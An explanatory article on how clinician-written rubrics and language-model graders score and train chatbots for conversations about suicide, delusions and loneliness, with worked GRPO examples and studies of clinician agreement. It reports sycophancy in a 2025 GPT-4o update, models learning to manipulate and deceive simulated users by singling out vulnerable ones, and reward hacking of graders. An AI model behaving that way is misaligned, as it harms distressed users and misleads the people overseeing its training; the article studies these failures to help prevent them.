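# Language-model graders that apply clinicians' rubrics to chatbot conversations about wellbeing

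## How clinicians' criteria become a training reward

A language-model grader is a language model that checks whether a chatbot's response meets each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. Most rubrics attach points to every criterion. For conversations about wellbeing (suicidal thoughts, delusions, loneliness, reliance on the chatbot itself), clinicians write the rubric or help to write it. Developers first used graders to test chatbots and now also use them for training. In training, a short formula turns the grader's decisions into a single number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses get higher rewards. Technical papers call the grader a "judge" or "verifier" and the model in training the "policy".

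Clinicians write their criteria once, and the grader can then apply them to any number of responses. But the reward depends only on the text of the conversation, not on a user's sleep, symptoms or loneliness a month later. A model can therefore get steadily better at satisfying the rubric without anyone knowing whether its users are better off.

### Why developers look beyond user approval

Users already give free feedback by clicking thumbs-up or staying in the conversation, but both are poor training targets for conversations about wellbeing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up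 and thumbs-down clicks, which the company believes helped to weaken the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The update made several changes at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

A controlled experiment supports this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. This is a concern here because people in acute distress are also a small minority of users, so what happened to them would barely change an average approval score.

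Real users seem to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, raised people's trust in the model. Time spent is a similarly flawed measure. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would serve the user better.

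Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery comes from training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how imperfect human feedback can push a model towards agreement, and finds that a measured bias in the reward predicts which way the model's behaviour drifts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The study used small models and fixed sets of answer pairs, so its results may not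 hold for training on live thumbs-up clicks at ChatGPT's scale. Still, if Yang and colleagues are right, dropping user approval as a reward will not remove flattery the model has already learned, and a rubric would need criteria that target it.

The natural training target would be a later change in the user's own condition. Almost nobody trains on this because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, platforms rarely observe what happens after a conversation, the effect arrives late, and it is hard to know which of many responses to credit. That leaves expert opinion, and experts are scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives as 1.2 million people a week. Psychiatrists and psychologists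 reviewed just over 1,800 responses for OpenAI's work.

Training would need far more than that. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early demonstration of the method, used about 20,000 medical prompts and drew 16 responses to each. One pass through a set that size produces about 320,000 responses. With 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, grading them takes 2.2 to 6.4 million separate decisions.

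### From a list of criteria to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods used here, had its clearest successes with language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a reply to a frightened person is good. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes how developers first asked a language model for one overall score, then gave it longer and more specific instructions that eventually became rubrics.

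The first step is to write the criteria and assign each one a value. In HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points. Gunjal and colleagues labeled their criteria and converted the labels to weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". Language models wrote most of these rubrics from reference answers, so experts shaped them only indirectly. This is common in the literature, and a reader should check who wrote the rubric before calling a result clinical.

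Next, the model being trained answers the same prompt several times. The answers differ because its choice of words involves chance. The number of answers per prompt varies by study. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used 8.

The grader then reads each response alongside the rubric. In the set-up of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it receives the whole rubric at once and returns a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion. Its instructions are to answer yes to a criterion with several parts only when all of them hold. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) explains that a "yes" on a criterion with negative points means that the harm is present. The grader can also score a whole conversation. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), it computes the reward after the simulated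 interview ends.

A formula can combine the marks for each criterion into one reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe adding or averaging the marks as the default, with weights where some criteria matter more. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project on therapy chatbots, uses a weighted average of therapy-skill and safety scores. Alternatively, the grader can apply the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked slightly better in their experiments, but it hides how the grader weighed the criteria against one another.

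The last step changes the model. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The algorithm takes the rewards of all the responses to one prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each response is compared only with others in its group, so a mediocre response becomes more likely whenever the others are worse. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so a bad sentence in a high-scoring reply is reinforced as much as the good sentences around it. Many set-ups add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, although the widely available implementation documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO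 Trainer* leaves that penalty off by default.

### Testing a model and training one

The same grader and rubric can also serve as a test. Testing uses much the same first four steps but omits the fifth, so people read the score and the model doesn't change. VERA-MH, a clinician-designed rubric for conversations that involve suicide risk, is one such test.

When a grader is used for testing, wrongly passing an occasional response makes the score slightly too high. In training, the algorithm raises the probability of whatever the grader credited, mistakes included, so the model produces more of the responses that the grader wrongly passes. Researchers call this exploitation, or reward hacking. Thinking Machines' *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs*, a working recipe for this kind of training, includes a warning beside one of its scripts that a rising reward does not guarantee a better model.

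For that reason Mahmoud and colleagues trained with one grader and kept a panel of three others, from different model families, for evaluation only. A held-out grader can show that the training grader was too generous, but it cannot by itself show that the rubric left something out, since both apply the same rubric. OpenAI describes written guides to good and bad behaviour that help both to teach the model and to track it afterwards. A better score on such a measure mainly shows that the model learned to follow the guide.

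### The same three responses under two formulas

In an invented rubric with three criteria, a response gains 5 points if it asks about the user's safety, gains 3 if it names a crisis line, and loses 4 if it presents the chatbot as a replacement for other people. The first two criteria are presence-based because they reward a response for including something, while the third is absence-based because the response has to avoid something.

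A user writes late at night that nobody would miss them, and the model produces three replies. Response A asks whether the user is safe, gives a crisis number, and tells the user they need no one else now. Response B gives the crisis number and little more. Response C asks whether the user is safe and offers the model as a substitute for friends, but gives no crisis number.

One common formula divides the points earned by the positive points available, which total 8 here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as the standard choice, and HealthBench scores conversations the same way. Response A earns 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points, so it scores 4/8, or 0.50. Response B scores 3/8, or 0.375, and Response C scores 1/8, or 0.125. The group average is 0.33.

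Mahmoud and colleagues use a second formula that also gives credit for harms avoided. They add the points for positive criteria met to the points for negative criteria avoided, then divide by the total points in the rubric, ignoring minus signs. The denominator becomes 12. Response A still earns 8 points, B earns 3 + 4 = 7, and C earns 5.

| Response | Asks about safety | Names a crisis line | Replaces people | Earned ÷ positive points | Gap from average | With credit for avoided harm | Gap from average |
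|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 0.50 | +0.17 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| B | no | yes | no | 0.375 | +0.04 | 0.58 | +0.03 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.125 | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.14 |

Response A scores above the average under both formulas, so training reinforces it, including the sentence that tells a suicidal person they need no one else. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages under either formula are about +1.07 for A, +0.27 for B and −1.34 for C. They are identical because the second score is the first one rescaled and shifted (multiplied by 8, plus 4, divided by 12), and GRPO removes both changes. Switching to the second formula would raise Response A's reported test score from one-half to two-thirds but would have no effect on training here.

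Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the second formula's pushes a third smaller. The treatment of scores below zero matters more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises any response's negative score to zero, so a reply that only offered the chatbot as a substitute for friends would score 0, the same as a reply about the weather. With credit for avoided harm, those replies score 0 and 0.33, so training can reinforce the second over the first. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench lets single conversations score below zero and clips only the average over all of them, which suits a test.

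When points are added up, training reinforces Response A as a whole because its good parts outweigh the harmful one. It doesn't reward the harm for its own sake, since Response C contains the same fault and training makes that response less likely. The sum also scores the best answer correctly. A fourth response that asked about safety, named the crisis line and left out the harmful sentence would score 1.00 under either formula. Including it would make the average under the first formula 0.50, equal to Response A's score, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage Response A. The problem arises when the model rarely produces that fourth response, because Response A can then score above the average.

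A larger penalty helps. The −4 penalty would have to be worse than −5 for Response B to outscore Response A, and worse than −8 for Response A to fall below this group's average (with negative scores left as they are). A rubric with twenty positive criteria would need a larger penalty still, because a response can earn more points to offset it. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* attaches large penalties to safety failures, but they apply only when the grader detects the failure.

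The grader's reliability also changes how much each criterion counts. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as the average score the grader gives to responses that truly meet it, minus the average it gives to those that do not. The criterion's effective weight is its points multiplied by that gain. Suppose the grader recognises a safety question 80% of the time when one is present and wrongly reports one 20% of the time when it is absent. The gain is 0.6, so the clinicians' +5 acts like a +3. If the same grader makes no errors on a +3 criterion about crisis lines, the two criteria count equally, although the clinicians meant the safety question to count more. Equalising the gains can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it with one small grader, using the true answers to do so, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on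 one dataset.

### Letting the worst fault decide

The deeper objection to adding up the scores is that points on one criterion can offset points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same points, though the reminder is much easier to produce. Training a model to raise its total reward therefore favors collecting the easy points first.

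For each of five dimensions of a conversation, VERA-MH instead has the grader answer a series of mostly yes-or-no questions about possible faults, from most to least severe. The grader stops at the first fault it finds and rates the dimension "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", depending on the fault, even if the conversation does well elsewhere in that dimension. It rates the dimension "best practice" only if it finds no faults.

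Applied to the invented example, with all three criteria on a single scale, the rule might treat replacing other people as high potential for harm and failing to ask about safety as suboptimal. If the three ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, Response A scores 0, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. The average is 0.17, only Response B beats it, and training now pushes Response A down. (VERA-MH itself keeps its dimensions apart, and these three criteria would probably fall under different ones. Anyone who wanted to train on it would have to combine five ratings into one reward, and simply adding them would let the dimensions compensate for one another again.)

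This rule also has drawbacks. Response B wins by default, although it is not a good reply because it never asks whether the person is safe. Responses A and C tie, although one of them gave a crisis number. If every response in a group contains the worst fault, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Hugging Face's software records how often groups have equal rewards. A sum would still have separated the bad responses from the worse ones, so a strict rule seems best suited to a model that already avoids the fault some of the time.

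Several training methods mix the two approaches. *CARE* (2026) adds up points as usual but multiplies the total by zero if the response breaks any hard constraint. If one constraint forbids replacing people, Responses A and C drop to 0 and B keeps its 0.375. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, so the result depends on which criteria clinicians mark as essential. If they mark only the safety question, Response B drops to 0 while A, the harmful reply, keeps its 0.50 and leads B by more than it did under the plain sum.

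*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains. Suppose one group, worth 7 points, contains the crisis line and the ban on replacing people, and another, worth 5, contains only the safety question. Response B then scores 7/12, or 0.58, and Responses A and C score 5/12, or 0.42, so giving the crisis number no longer makes up for the sentence about needing no one else. Points still add up across groups, so Responses A and C keep full credit for asking about safety.

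## Studies of how far clinicians agree with one another

Developers check a grader by comparing its decisions with clinicians', and the result depends partly on how often the clinicians agree with one another. If two psychiatrists give the same verdict on 74% of responses, a grader that copied one of them perfectly would match the other only 74% of the time. A developer who didn't know how often the psychiatrists agreed would probably blame the grader for the disagreement. For this reason, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports both how often a model grader matched the majority of clinicians and how often each clinician matched the majority of the others.

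Disagreement among clinicians also matters for training, because the reward is a single number. Where clinicians differ, that number reflects either one view or a compromise the developer invented.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same rating. OpenAI reported 71% to 77% among the clinicians who rated its models' responses. Such a figure means little without knowing how often the raters used each answer, because two people who both answer "fine" nearly every time will often agree even if they never notice the same problem.

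Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the raw agreement with the agreement that would arise if each rater handed out the same mix of answers at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each judge 100 responses and agree on 74. If both call half the responses undesirable, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and kappa is 0.24 ÷ 0.50 = 0.48. If both call only a fifth undesirable, expected chance agreement rises to 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), and kappa falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.32 = 0.19.

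| | Each objects to half | Each objects to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 37 | 7 |
| Only one objects | 26 | 26 |
| Neither objects | 37 | 67 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The lower kappa is fair because the clinicians often object to different responses. Each objects to 20 of the 100 responses, but both object to only 7 of them. A grader that never objected to anything would agree with either clinician on 80 responses, while the clinicians agree with each other on 74.

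In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology labeled 94 items. They agreed on whether a referral was necessary for 81% of items, but on the exact level of severity for only 63%. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were almost equal (0.50 and 0.51). Most of the items called for a referral, so chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement on that question, compared with about 24% on severity.

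Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar principle but can handle any number of raters, and it can count a large gap between ratings as worse than a small one. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also fall below zero, even when the raters don't hold opposite opinions about individual responses. For example, if one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1.

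The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. Researchers report it for a single rater or for the average of several, which is more reliable. An ICC is low when raters disagree. It is also low when the responses are all about equally good, because there is then little real difference to detect.

### A claim of "strong alignment"

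*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots acting as counsellors. A simulated client steered them towards harm over up to ten turns, and a model grader then judged how harmful each conversation was. To check the grader, two annotators with counselling training independently judged 100 conversations. The grader matched the annotators on 78% to 87% of conversations, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.39, which Lee and colleagues describe as both "strong alignment" and "fair agreement". They do not report how far the annotators agreed with each other.

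The counts can be reconstructed from their other statistics. Annotator A called 82 of 91 conversations harmful. The grader also called 75 of those 82 harmful, along with 5 of the other 9. It agreed with A on 86.8% of conversations, while a program that always answered "harmful" would have agreed on 90.1%. Annotator B called 67 of 90 conversations harmful. The grader agreed with B on 80%, compared with 74% for the constant answer, although it called 14 of the other 23 conversations harmful.

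"Strong" therefore describes how well the grader catches harm, but not how well it recognises an acceptable conversation. The annotators may not have done much better. Both gave a verdict on 86 conversations and both found harm in 62, so they can have agreed on at most 70 of the 86, which gives a kappa of about 0.41. "Fair" is therefore the better word, and the grader might be close to the limit set by the annotators' disagreement.

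*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) also describes agreement generously. Two of its authors labelled 100 Reddit posts about using AI for mental health, with raw agreement of 0.74 to 0.95 and kappas of 0.37 to 0.60. They call this "substantial to near-perfect agreement". The description doesn't fit the kappas, but it does fit a third statistic they report, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most answers fall into one category.

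### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between psychiatrists. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored the 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each response.

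| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
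| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICCs for a single rater are all below 0.40, which is usually classed as "poor" reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still no better than "fair".

The three psychiatrists differed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three. They differed least over ADHD, where the average distance was 0.46 points. Jafari and colleagues find this paradoxical, since the safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is about 0.14 points and is based on 36 responses per topic.

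In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and generally passed a response that did no active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 (92%) a 2 for boundaries.

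Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such ratings represents no clinician's view, and the boundaries factor illustrates this. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, which the scale defines as a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Psychiatrist C gave 163 of those responses a 2, which means no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. The midpoint, 3, means a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still a little too directive, which neither psychiatrist chose as a description of these 163 responses.

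### How much of the disagreement is principled

The boundaries scale may have caused some of that disagreement. Levels 3, 4 and 5 all require some statement of the chatbot's limits, while level 2 combines a missing disclaimer with overstepping. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends seeing a doctor therefore doesn't fit any level. C seems to have read the scale literally and given such replies a 2, while A gave credit for the recommendation. With two yes-or-no criteria, one for the disclaimer and one for the recommendation, they could have recorded the same facts. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot must give a disclaimer, but a team can settle that openly by assigning points when it writes the rubric.

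The statistics also support a weaker conclusion than the one Jafari and colleagues draw. They take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together. Alpha is negative mainly because psychiatrist C's scores are so far below the other two psychiatrists' scores. Likewise, C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses anyway.

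They also misread C's harm scores, describing C as the psychiatrist who saw the most potential for harm because those scores are the highest. On the printed scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C thought the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, but also less empathetic. That makes it harder to explain all of C's marks by a strict outlook. The high harm scores also help explain the low ICCs on those factors, because with averages between 3.9 and 4.8 there can't have been many dangerous responses to tell apart from the rest.

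Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same ratings a week later. Each outlook was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so its effect on the ratings can't be separated from that person's marking habits. Interviews after the rating may not resolve this, because psychiatrists can explain their habits as principles.

Evidence from general medicine suggests that stable differences between doctors explain little of their disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they answered "met" 77% of the time, this implies a kappa of a little under 0.4, which is only moderate agreement even on yes-or-no questions. Differences in overall strictness between physicians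 explained only 2.4% of the variation in their answers, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

This is compatible with the idea of clinical outlooks. A safety-first doctor might be strict only about risky replies, and the 81.8% would include that pattern as well as plain inconsistency. The data can't separate these explanations, because almost all the cases had just two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. They do suggest that a gap as large and uniform as the one between A and C may be unusual.

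Such a gap also matters less in training than in testing. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so marking everything one point lower doesn't affect the comparison. For training, clinicians need to agree on which response is better. C's boundary marks are therefore a problem for training because they are nearly all the same, not because they are low.

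A larger panel would be some help, although Jafari and colleagues suggest otherwise. By the standard formula for averaging raters, eight psychiatrists like these would bring the ICC for active listening to 0.75, which counts as excellent, and boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists to reach the same level. The average would then be stable, but it would still be a compromise that no individual psychiatrist had chosen, which is the stronger part of their argument.

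### What clearer criteria can fix

The eight factors in that study were broad, and agreement can be much higher when criteria are more specific. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who drifts from stress and poor sleep into psychotic beliefs. Four trained psychology students, not clinicians, rated each of the 449 replies. They agreed well on how far the model had recognised that the user was ill (alpha 0.76), but poorly on emotional support (0.35) and psychoeducation (0.27). They agreed least on whether a reply told the user to stop the conversation and see a professional (0.17).

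This is partly because recognition had four defined stages and the models ranged from some that recognised illness within days to some that never did, so there were plenty of real differences to detect. Among the four models that never recognised it, alpha for the same scale fell to around zero or below, even though the students agreed most about these models.

The flag failed for a different reason. One student applied it to 38% of replies and another to 6%, because they disagreed about whether recommending treatment was enough. Sterna and colleagues split it into two definitions, one for any recommendation of professional help and one for explicit advice to use the chatbot less or not at all. Two coders then rated 43 replies and reached kappas of 0.68 and 0.90. The raters were different and fewer this time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original kappa of 0.17, but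 such a large rise is hard to explain unless the original wording was at fault.

Work on suicide risk shows a similar improvement. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with a later version of the rubric. For psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial agreement on specific criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write. The raters were not experts in the field, though, and may have agreed more easily because they had no clinical outlook of their own.

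Specific criteria do not guarantee agreement. The trainees in the study by Lyu and colleagues used four narrow safety checks that they had helped to define. They agreed on the check about crisis resources for 80 of 94 items (kappa 0.59), but on all the labels for only 41 items. Three clinicians rated conversations with simulated teenagers for *SAFE-Teen* (2026) and reached an alpha of 0.55 after two rounds of calibration. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to real differences in judgement about when a criterion applies.

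Missing information is another cause of disagreement that rubric writers can address. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% when nothing was uncertain and 13% when the medical question had no settled answer. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues in an interview that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response, and may each imagine somebody different. Test cases could include more information about the user, but this would probably reduce disagreement only modestly, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

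Jafari and colleagues are wary of pushing calibration much further, because clinicians who discuss their ratings for long enough may just conform to one another. Raters using a rubric should conform to some extent, since they are supposed to apply the written rule whatever they think of it. A high kappa therefore shows only that clinicians read the criterion the same way. They could agree perfectly on whether a response contains a disclaimer and still be wrong to think that disclaimers help anyone.

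### Majority votes, vote shares and separate graders

When clinicians still disagree about a criterion, the simplest option is to take a majority vote, but this hides the dissent. If two of three clinicians think a response meets a criterion worth 6 points, the response earns all 6, just as it would if the vote had been unanimous. Later checks of the grader against the majority verdict leave out the dissent too. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, mental health professionals agreed with one another only moderately, at kappas of 0.43 to 0.57, yet an automated method matched their majority verdict at up to 0.82. Both results can be correct, because a majority verdict is more stable than any one rater's, but a reader who saw only the 0.82 would greatly overestimate how much the professionals agreed. Majority voting also needs at least three raters to settle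 a disagreement. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had two, so most disagreements were ties.

Keeping the spread of ratings avoids this loss. This is easy for a yes-or-no criterion, because the share of clinicians who said yes shows the whole split. The response in the example would earn 4 points out of 6. The objection that an average represents nobody is weaker here than on a 5-point scale, because "two out of three" describes how the panel split.

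On longer scales, an average can hide disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 5, 3 and 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often form clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around a middle value, and describes a reward model that predicts the whole distribution. GRPO still needs one number, so the developer has to choose how to reduce the distribution, such as by taking the mean, the lowest rating, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest rating would favour a response that everyone found acceptable over one that split the panel, which seems a sensible default for suicide risk. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts diverge sharply, the system should behave more cautiously or pass the case to a person.

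Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of handling disagreement among raters when training models. They collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany, and used them to train models to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they used a majority vote, and only 0.039 when they kept just the responses on which all raters agreed. They present this as a case for preserving disagreement, but it is at least as good a case for not discarding data, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses. No clinicians took part, and the outcome was toxicity, so the ranking of methods may not carry over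 to mental health.

The choice also affects which grader a developer chooses. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of text. Choosing a grader by how well it matched a single "correct" label could lead to one that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by allowing for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. This would distinguish two clinicians who firmly disagree from two who were both unsure and happened to pick different answers. When each rater must pick just one answer, neither a vote nor the distribution of answers can show that difference.

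A developer could instead build a separate grader for each clinical outlook, such as one that follows A's priorities and another that follows C's. Each would at least apply a coherent view. But the groups are difficult to form. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that many small groups leave too little data for each, while a few large ones hide the differences inside them. Ali and colleagues trained models separately on ratings from men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants. The models behaved differently, but within each group the raters' alpha on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement remained. Raters grouped by clinical outlook might agree more. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their outlook before they start rating, which would make it possible to test this.

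Even with good groups, somebody has to decide which grader supplies the reward. This may be straightforward for a service with one purpose. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to clinicians who share its approach. The decision is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because a user may be idly asking about coping strategies or may be in danger, and the first message often doesn't show which.

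## Comparisons of model graders with clinicians

A grader has to apply clinicians' criteria roughly as those clinicians would, whichever clinicians the developer decides to follow. Several teams have checked this by giving clinicians and graders the same responses and similar instructions. Their results ranged from graders that agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with one another to graders that did little better than chance. The results varied partly because the teams' instructions differed in how specific they were and partly because the teams used different statistics.

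### The validation of VERA-MH

The most thorough check is of VERA-MH, the rubric for conversations that involve suicide risk. Its developer, the mental health company Spring Health, published the results in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Clinicians designed ten fictional users who differed in suicide risk and in how openly they talked about it. Three language models played these users in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

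Six licensed clinicians, each with at least eight years' experience, rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part in each. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists read each conversation and filled in a 30-item form. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, was supportive, and kept within the proper limits of an AI. Each rating was either one of the three described earlier, from best practice to high potential for harm, or "not relevant" if the conversation showed no sign of risk. Four model graders (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used the same items.

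The three clinicians reached an overall alpha of 0.77 and gave the same answer on 336 of the 450 ratings (90 conversations times five dimensions). The graders' alphas against the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These higher alphas don't show that the graders are better than the clinicians, because a majority verdict varies less than one clinician's ratings. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, about as often as the clinicians disagreed with one another (229 of 1,350).

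The study also compares the graders with the psychologist alone, and the alphas are almost identical (0.76 to 0.81). This adds little independent evidence, because the consensus is already very close to the opinion of two psychologists. The other two raters outvoted the psychologist on only 7 of the 450 ratings, compared with about 38 if each of the three had been equally likely to be the odd one out.

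Each grader also scored the same conversations consistently over five runs, with alphas ranging from 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.98 for GPT-4o. The four graders agreed less with each other, at 0.78 overall and between 0.73 and 0.87 for individual pairs.

### What the graders missed

The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" on 106 ratings. GPT-5.2 matched 90 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 82, and the other two graders fell in between. Sensitivity, the share of these ratings that a grader matched, therefore ranged from 77% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sensitivity despite having the highest overall alpha, so a developer who chose a grader by its alpha would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

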